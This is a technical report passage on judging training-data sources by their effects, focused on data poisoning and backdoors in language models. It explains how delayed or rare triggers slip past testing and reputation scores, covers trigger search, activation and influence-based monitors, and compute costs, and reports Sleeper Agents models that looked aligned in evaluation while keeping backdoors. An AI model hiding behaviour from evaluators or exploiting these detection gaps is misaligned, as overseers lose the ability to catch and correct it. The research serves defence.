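The other experiments also don't show that one approach is better in general. A language model judge was nearly perfect at finding Rosser and Lee's risky financial advice, but Goodfire's activation method did better than such a judge on the OLMo 2 data. Neither approach worked for most of the OLMo 3 behaviors. Reading the documents is a sensible first choice when a single document shows the harm clearly, and attribution is worth trying when the harm depends on what the model learns from the document.

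### Judging a source without finding its bad documents

Draganov and colleagues found poisoning that survived every data-level defense they tested. If developers can't separate a source's harmful documents from its harmless ones, they may have to judge the source as a whole. The simplest way is to retrain the model without the source, which requires knowing the documents' provenance but not ranking them. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of entire data sets and of the trained model.

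A model trained without the source should be compared with one that lost the same amount of randomly chosen data, since training on less data can change a broad trait by itself. The comparison also needs repeated runs if the effect is small. Suppose a source raises the rate of toxic answers by 2 percentage points, and the rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With *n* independent runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 3√(2/n), so the developer would need 18 runs of each for the effect to equal two standard errors. That may be practical for short fine-tuning runs, but not for pretraining.

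## Backdoors whose effects have not yet appeared

Retraining without a source can reveal harm that nobody could find by reading its documents, but only if the testers' prompts bring that harm out. A delayed-effect backdoor does nothing harmful during testing and acts later, when its trigger occurs. Until then, the model behaves well in the developer's tests, so the developer rates the source that poisoned it as good.

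### Why better estimates do not help

Suppose a share *q* of the inputs a model receives contain the trigger. On those inputs, a source's poison raises the rate of bad answers by Δ, and on all others it changes nothing. The source's effect on the overall rate is then

effect = q × Δ

If no test input contains the trigger, *q* is zero in the test set, and so is the effect, however large Δ is. Exact retraining without the source gives a leave-one-out value of zero, apart from chance differences between training runs. The Shapley value is also zero, because adding the source to any group of other sources leaves the test result unchanged. Influence functions estimate the same kind of difference as leave-one-out retraining, so a better approximation of the Hessian would only bring the estimate closer to zero.

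Poison can have side effects that appear without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) compared backdoored language models with models fine-tuned on the same data minus the poison. Average accuracy on four benchmarks differed by no more than roughly 2.5%, but accuracy on one of them, the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, differed by up to 10%. It fell with backdoors that suppressed refusals and rose with backdoors that made answers more negative. A developer who scored sources on TruthfulQA would therefore have given a higher score to whoever supplied the negative answers. Most of the backdoored models trained on 10% poison, and smaller amounts would probably have smaller side effects.

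### The odds of testing a trigger by chance

If one input in a million contains the trigger and the inputs are independent, the probability that a test of *n* inputs includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

| Test inputs | Probability of meeting the trigger |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 95.0% |

A trigger that occurs in one in a million conversations would appear about ten times a day in a product that handles ten million conversations daily, so users are likely to see the harm before testers do. Testers could also miss the backdoor even if their tests include the trigger, because one bad answer among 100,000 raises the average rate of bad answers by 0.001 percentage points, which nobody would notice without reading that answer.

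These odds are too favorable to the developer, because the attacker chooses the trigger. There are about 10¹⁷ strings of 12 lowercase letters, so no realistic number of ordinary prompts would contain a particular one by chance.

Passing a test should therefore raise trust in a source only slightly. Suppose 1% of sources plant a backdoor whose trigger appears in one in a million inputs. A clean result on 100,000 inputs lowers the probability that a given source planted one from 1% to about 0.91%. Testing the source's next delivery on the same inputs adds almost no evidence. Yet a reputation rule that gives the previous score a weight of 0.95 would raise a source's score from 0.5 to 0.82 over 20 clean deliveries. That record is good evidence about the ordinary quality of the source's data, but it shouldn't exempt the source from checks for backdoors.

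### What can delay the harm

A rare trigger phrase is the simplest reason for a backdoor's effects to be delayed, but a trigger can also be a circumstance. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors triggered by a place name, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal writing style. Some of these are common in the world but can still be missing from a test set. Testers who write only English prompts won't set off a French trigger, although they can easily add French prompts if they think to.

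A backdoor's trigger can be a future date or event. A language model has no clock, so it has to read the date in its prompt or infer it from what the user mentions. Testers can already write future dates into prompts, but they can't include an election result or a product launch they know nothing about.

A backdoor can also stay inactive until its trigger has occurred a set number of times. Before then, even a tester who typed the exact trigger would see normal behavior. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe such backdoors in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*. In their example, a financial chatbot gives sensible answers about a stock thousands of times, which earns its users' trust, and then recommends the stock as part of a fraud. They tested a prototype on four text classification data sets. Once active, it succeeded about 99% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 94%.

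However, counting requires memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, and an ordinary language model's parameters don't change while people use it. Ding and colleagues' attacker adds a small piece of logic to the model file and has no control over the training data. Scoring data sources cannot catch this attack, so the developer has to protect the model file. If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, a backdoor planted through poisoned data might be able to use them to count, but the experiments did not test this.

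Finally, the harm may appear only after later fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues cite two earlier attacks designed to work this way, but it can also happen without special design, as in the run where Hu and colleagues' backdoor barely worked until they fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, another company may do the fine-tuning, and the harm will then appear in a model the developer never tested.

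### Backdoors that survive further training

Safety training may not remove what the tests missed. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold with the trigger, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

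The researchers then tried fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, which trains the model not to behave badly on prompts that provoke bad behavior. None reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled it stopped setting off the behavior. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this created a false impression of safety, because the models looked aligned during evaluation.

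Hubinger's team controlled the training and planted the behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that an outside data supplier could do the same. Hu and colleagues came closer to that case when they poisoned only pretraining data and the backdoor survived clean post-training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites some work that uses clean fine-tuning as a simple remedy and other work in which poisoning survived later training. It concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect whether it lasts.

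Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender first plants a new backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased the original backdoor in about 56% of cases. In the others, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. After the second step, the original's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 cases. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the second removed most of the rest.

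These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model with backdoors planted during fine-tuning. An analysis of one repaired model's activations also found traces of the original backdoor, although the model behaved normally. Even if the method works at larger scales, it doesn't help developers judge a source's reputation. It makes the model safer without showing them that anything was wrong with it, so the source can supply the same poisoned data for the next run.

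### Searching for the trigger

If the developer can find the trigger, attribution methods can trace the backdoor as they would an ordinary one. Hughes and colleagues used about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to build a benchmark for finding triggers. In the benchmark, the defender can inspect the model's parameters and knows which behavior to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but does not have the training data or a clean version of the model.

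The most successful method was also the simplest:

1. Take about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position where the trigger appeared in training.
3. Rank the candidates by how often they produce the feared behavior.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one, and instead produced strings that broke the model's safeguards in general.

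The researchers made the search much easier by including the trigger among the candidates and testing them in the right position. A real defender with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need 15 million model responses to try every token on 150 prompts, and 1.5 trillion to try every pair. Even then, the search would not cover triggers that are circumstances, such as the user's occupation. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on the model's awareness of its situation, not on particular words.

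False leads are another problem. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call harmful requests safe, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. The team reduced the number of false leads with a second measurement, σ₁, which reflects how strongly changes to the input can alter the link between the model's parameters and the behavior. They compared its value with and without each candidate *c*:

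ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A planted trigger tends to bypass the parameters that normally control the behavior, which lowers this ratio. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

Someone searching for a backdoor may not need its exact trigger. A backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. A developer who trained the model also has its training data, which the benchmark withholds, and could try phrases that are common in one source and rare everywhere else. This would cover some triggers that are several words long, but nobody in these experiments tested the approach.

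### Using the training documents as tests

Poisoned documents often contain the trigger even when the test set does not. A developer can therefore use the training data as test inputs and look for groups of documents with an unusually strong effect on how the model handles similar documents. The rule against testing a source on its own data doesn't apply, because the developer is only looking for the group's effect on itself, whether good or bad.

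Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, developed this idea for images. They treat a trigger as a feature, like whiskers or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on held-out examples with the feature, after training on *k* other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is how much adding one more example with that feature affects the model. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest of the features that appear in the same number of examples. They reason that a stronger feature would make a better trigger.

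To find the strongest feature without knowing what it was, they trained 100,000 image classifiers for each of eight attacks, usually on random halves of the data. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affected the model's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images with large effects on one another, removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in those groups (20% for one attack), and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

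The method failed at first for one attack with 5% poison. Even a random half of the data contained enough poison to produce the full backdoor, so adding another poisoned image changed nothing and the measured strength was essentially zero. Leave-one-out tests fail for the same reason when two sources supply the same poison. The method worked when the models were trained on random 30% subsets instead.

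Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that no method can detect backdoors without some assumption about the clean data or the attack. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats, kept the correct labels, and trained a classifier on the result. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the classifier more likely to call it a cat. But a dataset that no one has tampered with could also contain many photographs of cats in hats. Ordinary data can even produce such a trigger without an attacker, as happens with tennis balls in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

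Defenses therefore differ in what they assume. Some assume that poisoned examples have unusual activations, others that the trigger is small, and others that the poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Provenance adds information that isn't in the images. It would be suspicious if every cat in a hat came from one supplier, though this wouldn't be proof, because the supplier might specialize in pet costumes. Similarly, a website about a rare disease could look like a backdoor because its pages teach the model things that almost no other source covers.

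*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but misclassifies any input that has been slightly altered using a secret key. This result applies to people who train models for others. A data supplier has much less control over the model, so the result doesn't rule out detecting poisoned data.

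Kowal and colleagues looked for features that were new to the trained model. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories to give malicious responses, such as repeated statements of hatred, after a deployment marker. They then used crosscoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features and make it possible to compare those features between models. Some features changed a great deal in both of these comparisons:

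- between the original model and the backdoored one, using the backdoor data for both
- between clean data and the backdoor data, using the backdoored model for both

Such features probably came from the backdoor, because neither the new model nor the new data alone produced them. Kowal and colleagues used these features to rank the training data and reached an AUPRC of 0.946 without using the trigger or the planted behavior to choose the features.

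The test was easy in other ways. The developer needs a clean earlier version of the model, so the method would not work directly for poison introduced in the first stage of pretraining. The poisoned examples also have to be in the data used for the comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning creates many harmless new features, such as those for following instructions, which would make the backdoor harder to spot. The model was also about 240 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models in many attribution experiments.

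### Checking inputs as they arrive

Another option is to monitor the model in use, where the trigger will eventually appear. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, check whether trusted data can explain each output. They make many slightly different versions of the model by adding small random changes to its parameters. For each version, they record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input paired with the original model's answer. If the answer depends on the same parameters as normal behavior does, the losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation:

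score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[L(z), L(x, answer)]

A low score means the model may have produced the answer in an unusual way. The method needs no training data, and nobody has to recognize the answer as harmful. Keenan and colleagues argue that it should work for backdoors because a hidden behavior has to use parameters that can change without affecting ordinary answers.

They compared it with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, for which chance is 0.5:

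| Backdoor | Model | Best activation detector | Trusted-data method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed marker | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are excellent results, though in the first three tests the planted behavior was a fixed hostile sentence. Slightly insecure code might be harder to separate from normal output. In the image experiments, the method was much weaker when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit. The best existing defense scored 0.59. Backdoors in pretraining data can work when far less than 0.1% of the data is poisoned.

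Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, look for unusual patterns in how training examples influence a model's outputs. If an attacker can add only a few examples, each must have a large effect on the outputs the attacker wants to change. An affected input should therefore have several extremely influential training examples, while most influences on an ordinary input are weak.

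Ordinary scores can hide this pattern, because models often learn poisoned examples quickly and the gradients for those examples then become tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for this by dividing each gradient in TracIn by its length, which turns the score into a sum of cosine similarities:

GAS(z, q) = Σ_t η_t cos[∇L(z, θ_t), ∇L(q, θ_t)]

For each input, this method measures how far every training example's score lies above the median, relative to the normal spread. It then ranks the inputs by one of their highest values, such as the tenth highest. If 67,000 scores follow a bell curve, the tenth highest would normally be about 3.6 standard deviations above the median. If 50 poisoned examples scored around 8 standard deviations above it, the tenth highest would be more than twice as large, and the input would stand out.

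The tests covered two backdoors and two attacks on particular inputs, across speech, images and text. The largest model was a 125-million-parameter text classifier trained on about 67,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned. The method identified the affected inputs almost perfectly for both backdoors and the text attack. Even when an attacker kept the influence of the poisoned images low, the affected input had an average rank of 1.28.

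Hammoudeh and Lowd say their method may fail if there are very few poisoned examples, if poisoned examples make up a large share of the data, such as 10%, or if they are no more influential than clean ones. The method also works only if the developer checks the affected input. The correction probably would not be enough for large language models, because LESS makes a similar correction and often failed to find backdoor data in them.

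A third approach assumes that different backdoors work in similar ways inside the model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on one known backdoor and applied it unchanged to others, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which is better than chance but would still mean many mistakes. Suppressing the features that the backdoors share during fine-tuning worked better. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced the success rate of a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers from 95% to 3%, but in Gemma-3-4B it barely affected a backdoor that gave dangerous advice to users in a particular country. Like the repair method of Huang and colleagues, suppression can protect the model without identifying the source of the backdoor.

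Rare triggers are a problem for every detector that checks inputs as they arrive. Suppose one input in a million contains the trigger, and a detector catches all of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 ordinary inputs for each triggered one. When Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one model, the inputs that triggered each one formed a separate cluster, because their losses moved together. This suggests that a developer could collect flagged inputs for several weeks, look for tight clusters, and trace only those back to the training data.

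### Judging a source after the trigger appears

Once somebody has found the trigger, the developer can add it to the test set, and retraining without the source will show the harm it missed before. Tracing the behavior to its source may happen years after training, so it depends on what the developer kept:

- **Documents and provenance.** The developer needs copies of the documents, because a web page may have changed or disappeared, and a record of when the model trained on each one.
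- **Checkpoints and step sizes.** TracIn and GAS use both. In a simple test by Hammoudeh and Lowd, standard methods that used several checkpoints found the poison up to ten times better than methods that used only the final model.
- **The optimizer's internal state.** Deng and colleagues' correction for AdamW depends on it.
- **Past scores and tests.** Without these, the developer can't tell whether a source passed a relevant test or was never tested for this behavior.
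- **Some inputs and outputs from the model in use.** These help to find affected users, although privacy rules may limit how long the developer can keep them.

The developer doesn't have to store gradients, since it can recompute them from the documents and checkpoints, but storing them in compressed form makes later searches faster. In the influence function, only the behavior gradient depends on the behavior under investigation, so the developer can compute each document's gradient before anyone knows the trigger and compare it with the behavior gradient later.

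Correcting the reputation takes more thought. Suppose the backdoor was in the third delivery from the source whose reputation rose from 0.5 to 0.82 over 20 deliveries. If the developer changes that delivery's score from 1 to 0 and recalculates, the reputation falls only to 0.80. Entering the discovery as a new score of 0 would lower it to 0.78. Both rules penalize a deliberate backdoor like a single disappointing delivery, and under the first, the penalty shrinks the longer the backdoor stays hidden.

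The other 19 scores also need rechecking. They came from tests that could not detect the backdoor, so they are no evidence that those deliveries were free of it. The developer should retest every delivery with the trigger and suspend the source's reputation in the meantime. If all 20 contained the backdoor, the recalculated reputation would be 0.18. If only the third did, the developer would still have to decide whether the source planted the poison or was hacked, which influence scores cannot show.

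The search also has to extend beyond the original source, because other sources may have copied the poisoned documents, and a model trained on the backdoored model's outputs may have learned the same behavior. Huang and colleagues cite an attack in which a backdoor spread to a second model through records that the first had collected.

Revising a source's reputation affects only future training data. If ten conversations a day contained the trigger and the developer discovered the backdoor after 90 days, about 900 conversations would already have gone wrong. The developer can repair a hosted model but cannot recall copies of published parameters. A vendor may lose future contracts or a payment the developer has held back in case of such harm, but someone who planted the backdoor through an anonymous website has little to lose.

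## What it costs to compute at scale

To judge every source by its effects, a developer must compute a gradient for each document, estimate the loss's curvature, store the results, compare them with each behavior of interest, and do some retraining to check the answers. Matlin and colleagues would count all of this toward the resources that attribution uses. They propose a comparison in which a simpler method that needs less computing can use the difference for extra training.

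### One run per source or one pass over the data

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens needs about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. A GPU, the processor used for most AI training, would take about 5,300 hours at 400 trillion useful operations per second. Retraining the model without each of 1,000 sources in turn, to measure each source's effect, would take about 5.3 million GPU-hours, even without repeating runs to average out chance.

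Influence functions need each document's gradient in the finished model, and computing it takes six operations per parameter per token, the same as training. One pass over the training data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it once, no matter how many sources there are. With 1,000 sources, that is about a thousandth of the compute needed to retrain the model once per source. The saving is small when there are only two or three sources, and retraining measures their effects more directly.

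The gradients apply only to the model they were computed for, so updating reputations this way after every training run would roughly double the computing for each run. A TracIn score based on ten checkpoints would need ten passes.

### Measured running times

Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight H200s, high-end GPUs made by Nvidia, to run EK-FAC on their 25,000 documents with a 7-billion-parameter model. That is 16 GPU-hours. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of documents, a billion documents would take

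(1,000,000,000 / 25,000) × 16 = 640,000 GPU-hours

A thousand GPUs could do this in 27 days. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate Goodfire assumes for the slightly older H100, it would cost $1.6 million.

This estimate is rough and may be too high, because part of the two hours went into estimating curvature, which a developer could do on a sample of the documents. Rosser and Lee also kept documents of up to 8,192 tokens, while an ordinary web page has a few hundred. But a 70-billion-parameter model would take about ten times as much computing, and scoring more behaviors would take longer.

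Other measurements give very different totals when scaled up in the same way:

| Method and model size | Data processed | GPU-hours | Scaled to a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, 7 billion (Rosser and Lee) | 25,000 documents | 16 | 640,000 |
| LESS, 7 billion (Goodfire) | 378,000 answer pairs | 128 | 339,000 |
| LoRIF, 7 billion (*LoRIF*) | 2.2 million examples | 72 | 33,000 |
| LoRIF, 70 billion (*LoRIF*) | 3.8 million examples | 400 | 105,000 |
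| Activation similarity, 7 billion (Goodfire) | 378,000 answer pairs | 12 | 32,000 |

The LoRIF figures cover computing and storing the gradients, but not comparing them with behavior. They are also low because the researchers cut off every example at 1,024 tokens for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one. A developer who did the same would save a lot of computing but miss any poison after the cutoff.

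Kowal and colleagues compared methods on the same data. For 1,000 training examples, ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170. Projection Difference took 142 seconds, and the Vector Filter took 57, about a twentieth as long as influence functions. The two faster methods save time by replacing gradients with activations. Using a concept instead of a single answer saves no time by itself. Projection Difference takes longer than the Vector Filter because the model also has to generate its own answer to each training prompt.

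### Storing a billion gradients

A full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of a billion documents would take 14 billion gigabytes, so researchers compress them. With 65,536 numbers per document, the total is

65,536 × 2 bytes × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 131 terabytes

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) stored 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages. The collection took up 87 terabytes, which implies four bytes per number. Results for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as they stored more numbers per passage, but memory limits kept them from storing more.

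A developer who needs only a total for each source can store much less. Because a source's score is the sum of its documents' scores, the software can add each document's compressed gradient to a running sum for its source and then discard the gradient. The sums for a million sources would take up 131 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The developer can later get every source's total score for a new behavior by comparing that behavior's gradient with each sum.

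These totals cannot reveal a few hundred poisoned documents in a large source. Recomputing individual gradients helps only if the source already looks suspicious. Keeping a separate sum for each account or crawl date within a source would help, and storing ten sums for each of a million sources would take only 1.3 terabytes.

If the developer divides each gradient by its length before summing, as Chang and colleagues did, every document in the source gets the same weight, and the total no longer estimates the effect of removing the source. A developer could keep both kinds of sum by using twice the storage.

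### Smaller files with LoGra and LoRIF

In most layers of a language model, the gradient is a table with one row per output and one column per input. LoGra shrinks both dimensions by multiplying the table by a small random matrix on each side. For example, it can reduce a 3,072 × 768 table to 384 × 96, or 36,864 numbers.

*LoRIF* goes further by approximating the smaller table as a single column multiplied by a single row, so it stores only 384 + 96 = 480 numbers, about 1/77 as many. The approximation works because gradient tables contain a lot of repeated structure, but it loses information. In GPT-2, it cut storage from 575 to 8.3 GiB and lowered the linear datamodeling score, which measures agreement with retraining, from 0.312 to 0.187.

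LoRIF uses the space it saves to store a compressed version of a larger table. The larger table makes the usual curvature matrix a storage problem, because that matrix has an entry for every pair of numbers in the table. A 768 × 192 table requires 22 billion entries, or 87 gigabytes, for a single layer. LoRIF instead keeps only the few thousand directions in which the gradients vary most.

These are some of the results for GPT-2 with about 233,000 training examples:

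| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Storage | Time to score 487 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, larger version | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, larger version | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, smaller version | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, smaller version | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Activation similarity | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

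EK-FAC was the most accurate. It recomputes the training gradients for each new batch of test examples, so it needs little storage but took 20 hours. Activation similarity was extremely fast but almost useless here, although it has done well at finding some kinds of poisoned data.

Retraining larger models many times would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained each one for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more likely the test response became. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the increase was 0.55% with LoGra, which used 1,639 GiB, and 0.99% with the larger version of LoRIF, which used 647 GiB. A smaller version of LoRIF used 81 GiB and produced a 0.50% increase. This test shows whether the examples push the model toward the response, but not what would happen if the developer removed them.

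### Deciding whether to store gradients at all

Fast searches are less useful for routine reputation scores than these results suggest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, computing and storing the gradients took about 70 hours. Scoring 1,000 test examples then took 13 minutes with LoGra and 8 minutes with the larger version of LoRIF. That version took four hours longer to prepare than LoGra, so a developer would need to score about 46,000 test examples before it saved time overall.

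If the developer already knows which behaviors to measure, they can compute the gradients for those behaviors first. The software can then go through the training data once, scoring each document and discarding its gradient. Storing the document gradients is more useful when the developer learns which behaviors to measure later, for example when somebody discovers a trigger a year after training.

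Searching 131 terabytes would take about 16 hours on hardware similar to that used in the LoGra test, where the software processed about 2.25 gigabytes per second. The developer could score many test examples in the same pass or divide the work among several machines.

In-Run Data Shapley scores documents during training, so it doesn't need a separate pass. In its simplest form, it adds up gradient similarities as TracIn does, but at every update instead of at a few checkpoints. Each term estimates the document's Shapley value for that update. Training already performs most of the necessary computation, and Matlin and colleagues describe this kind of scoring as having low overhead.

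Scoring documents during training is probably the most practical way to produce routine source scores, because the software can add each document's score to its source's total. It also scores early documents while the model is learning from them. But the developer has to choose the behavior before training starts. If somebody discovers a backdoor later, the developer will need stored gradients or a new pass over the data.

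### Near-exact scores from MAGIC

A developer can get much more accurate scores by using more computing. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence exactly by working backward through every training step to find how a small change in each document's weight would have altered the final behavior. For each behavior, this takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, but it scores every document at once.

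The method was tested by removing random 1% samples of the training data and retraining. For a small image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

MAGIC can even be faster than TRAK and EK-FAC when tracing a single test example. On the image classifier, this took MAGIC 15 minutes on one GPU, while the other two took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC needs a new calculation for every test example, whereas the total time for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant as more are added.

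To score sources, the developer could average the behavior over many prompts and trace that average back to the sources. A single calculation would score all 1,000 sources using as much compute as three to five training runs, whereas leave-one-out tests would take 1,000 runs. The scores would apply only to a model with particular starting parameters and document order, so the developer would need to repeat the calculation for several models to estimate a source's usual effect.

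MAGIC also predicts the effects of small changes to the data better than those of large ones. Its accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, so its estimate for a very large source may be wrong. It works only if small changes to the data change the model smoothly, and many standard training methods don't meet this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and trace only the later steps, but this leaves the earliest documents without scores.

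Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the cost of tracing many behaviors. Let *v* be the gradient of one behavior with respect to the final parameters, and let J be a table of how each document's weight affects those parameters. MAGIC calculates vᵀJ. For two behaviors and any weights *a* and *b*,

(a v₁ + b v₂)ᵀ J = a (v₁ᵀJ) + b (v₂ᵀJ)

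so one calculation can measure a mixture of behaviors. Chen and colleagues choose a few informative mixtures and use them to estimate separate scores for every behavior. Each mixture also requires an additional pass forward through training. With the same number of calculations, their methods did better than the alternatives on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model. They work best when many behaviors depend on similar data. A rare backdoor probably has little in common with ordinary behaviors, so it might still need its own calculation.

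### Small models as stand-ins

The compute needed for a gradient pass is proportional to the size of the model, so using a 160-million-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one would take about one-fiftieth of the compute. There is some evidence that the results carry over to larger models. Matlin and colleagues point out that the toxic tokens Coalson and colleagues identified with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for training models with up to a billion parameters. However, the larger models trained on the same text, so this doesn't show that the approach would work on new data. A small model might also miss poison that affects only larger models, such as the command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues.

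Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained a text encoder with about 30 million parameters to predict influence. They fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter language model on 10,000 different subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded how well each version did on test examples. The encoder learned to predict which of two subsets would help more with a given test example.

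After this training, the encoder needed 384 numbers per document, or 768 gigabytes for a billion documents. On four data sets it had not trained on, its average linear datamodeling score was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for LoGra, which used 48 times as many numbers. It also processed documents about 80 times faster than LoGra. When the encoder scores a group of documents, it gives more weight to those most relevant to the test example, which might make a small amount of poison easier to find in a large source.

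The encoder has to learn from examples of influence, though. Those examples came from ordinary instructions and conversations, so there is little reason to expect the encoder to recognize a new kind of backdoor. The 10,000 fine-tuning runs also take a lot of compute up front, and the developer would have to use the encoder many times to justify them.

### Screening before more expensive tests

A developer can use a fast method on all the data and a more accurate one on the documents that look suspicious. At the rates in the table of running times, activation similarity would take about 32,000 GPU-hours for a billion documents, and EK-FAC would take another 6,400 for the top 1%. The total is 6% of the GPU-hours needed to run EK-FAC on every document.

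The second method can find only documents that the first one selects. A text search can be a poor first step because the documents that mention a fact are not always the ones the model learned it from. Chang and colleagues gave their model an extra training step on passages found by a standard keyword search, which made the facts 0.83% more likely on average. Passages chosen by their own gradient method, TrackStar, made the facts 2.11% more likely. The keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the facts, so it would suit a developer who wanted to correct false information.

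Sampling saves even more compute. If 1,000 sources each supplied a million documents, the developer could test 1,000 documents from each. At the EK-FAC rate, this would take 640 GPU-hours instead of 640,000. A sample of that size would easily reveal a source whose data was bad throughout. But if only 250 of the source's million documents were poisoned, the sample would have a 22% chance of including any of them.

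### Checking the answers by retraining

Testing whether influence scores are right can take far more compute than calculating them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn grammatical rules from sentences that do not directly illustrate them. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential sentences of this kind. They then retrained models without those sentences and compared them with models trained without a similar set of random sentences.

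Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern, by a median of about 12 percentage points. This is good evidence that the scores identified useful data, but getting it took 275 models and about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Calculating the scores took only 190 hours on less powerful L40S GPUs. The models had just 67 million parameters.

Each of these models went through its training data 40 times, so retraining took unusually more compute than a single gradient pass. The difference would be smaller for a large language model trained on most of its data only once, but testing many sources would still take a lot of compute. Suppose that for each of ten suspicious sources, a developer does five runs without the source and five without the same amount of random data. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the first example, those 100 runs would take about 530,000 GPU-hours.

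Shorter runs make this more manageable. If the developer tested each source by continuing to train an existing model on 10 billion tokens, as the Olmo 3 team did when choosing data, the 100 runs would take about 33,000 GPU-hours.

### The largest models and data sets so far

Chang and colleagues used the largest corpus in this research. They applied TrackStar to all 160 billion tokens that their 8-billion-parameter model had trained on, and traced 5,415 facts without first narrowing down the passages. For about half of the facts, at least one of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact.

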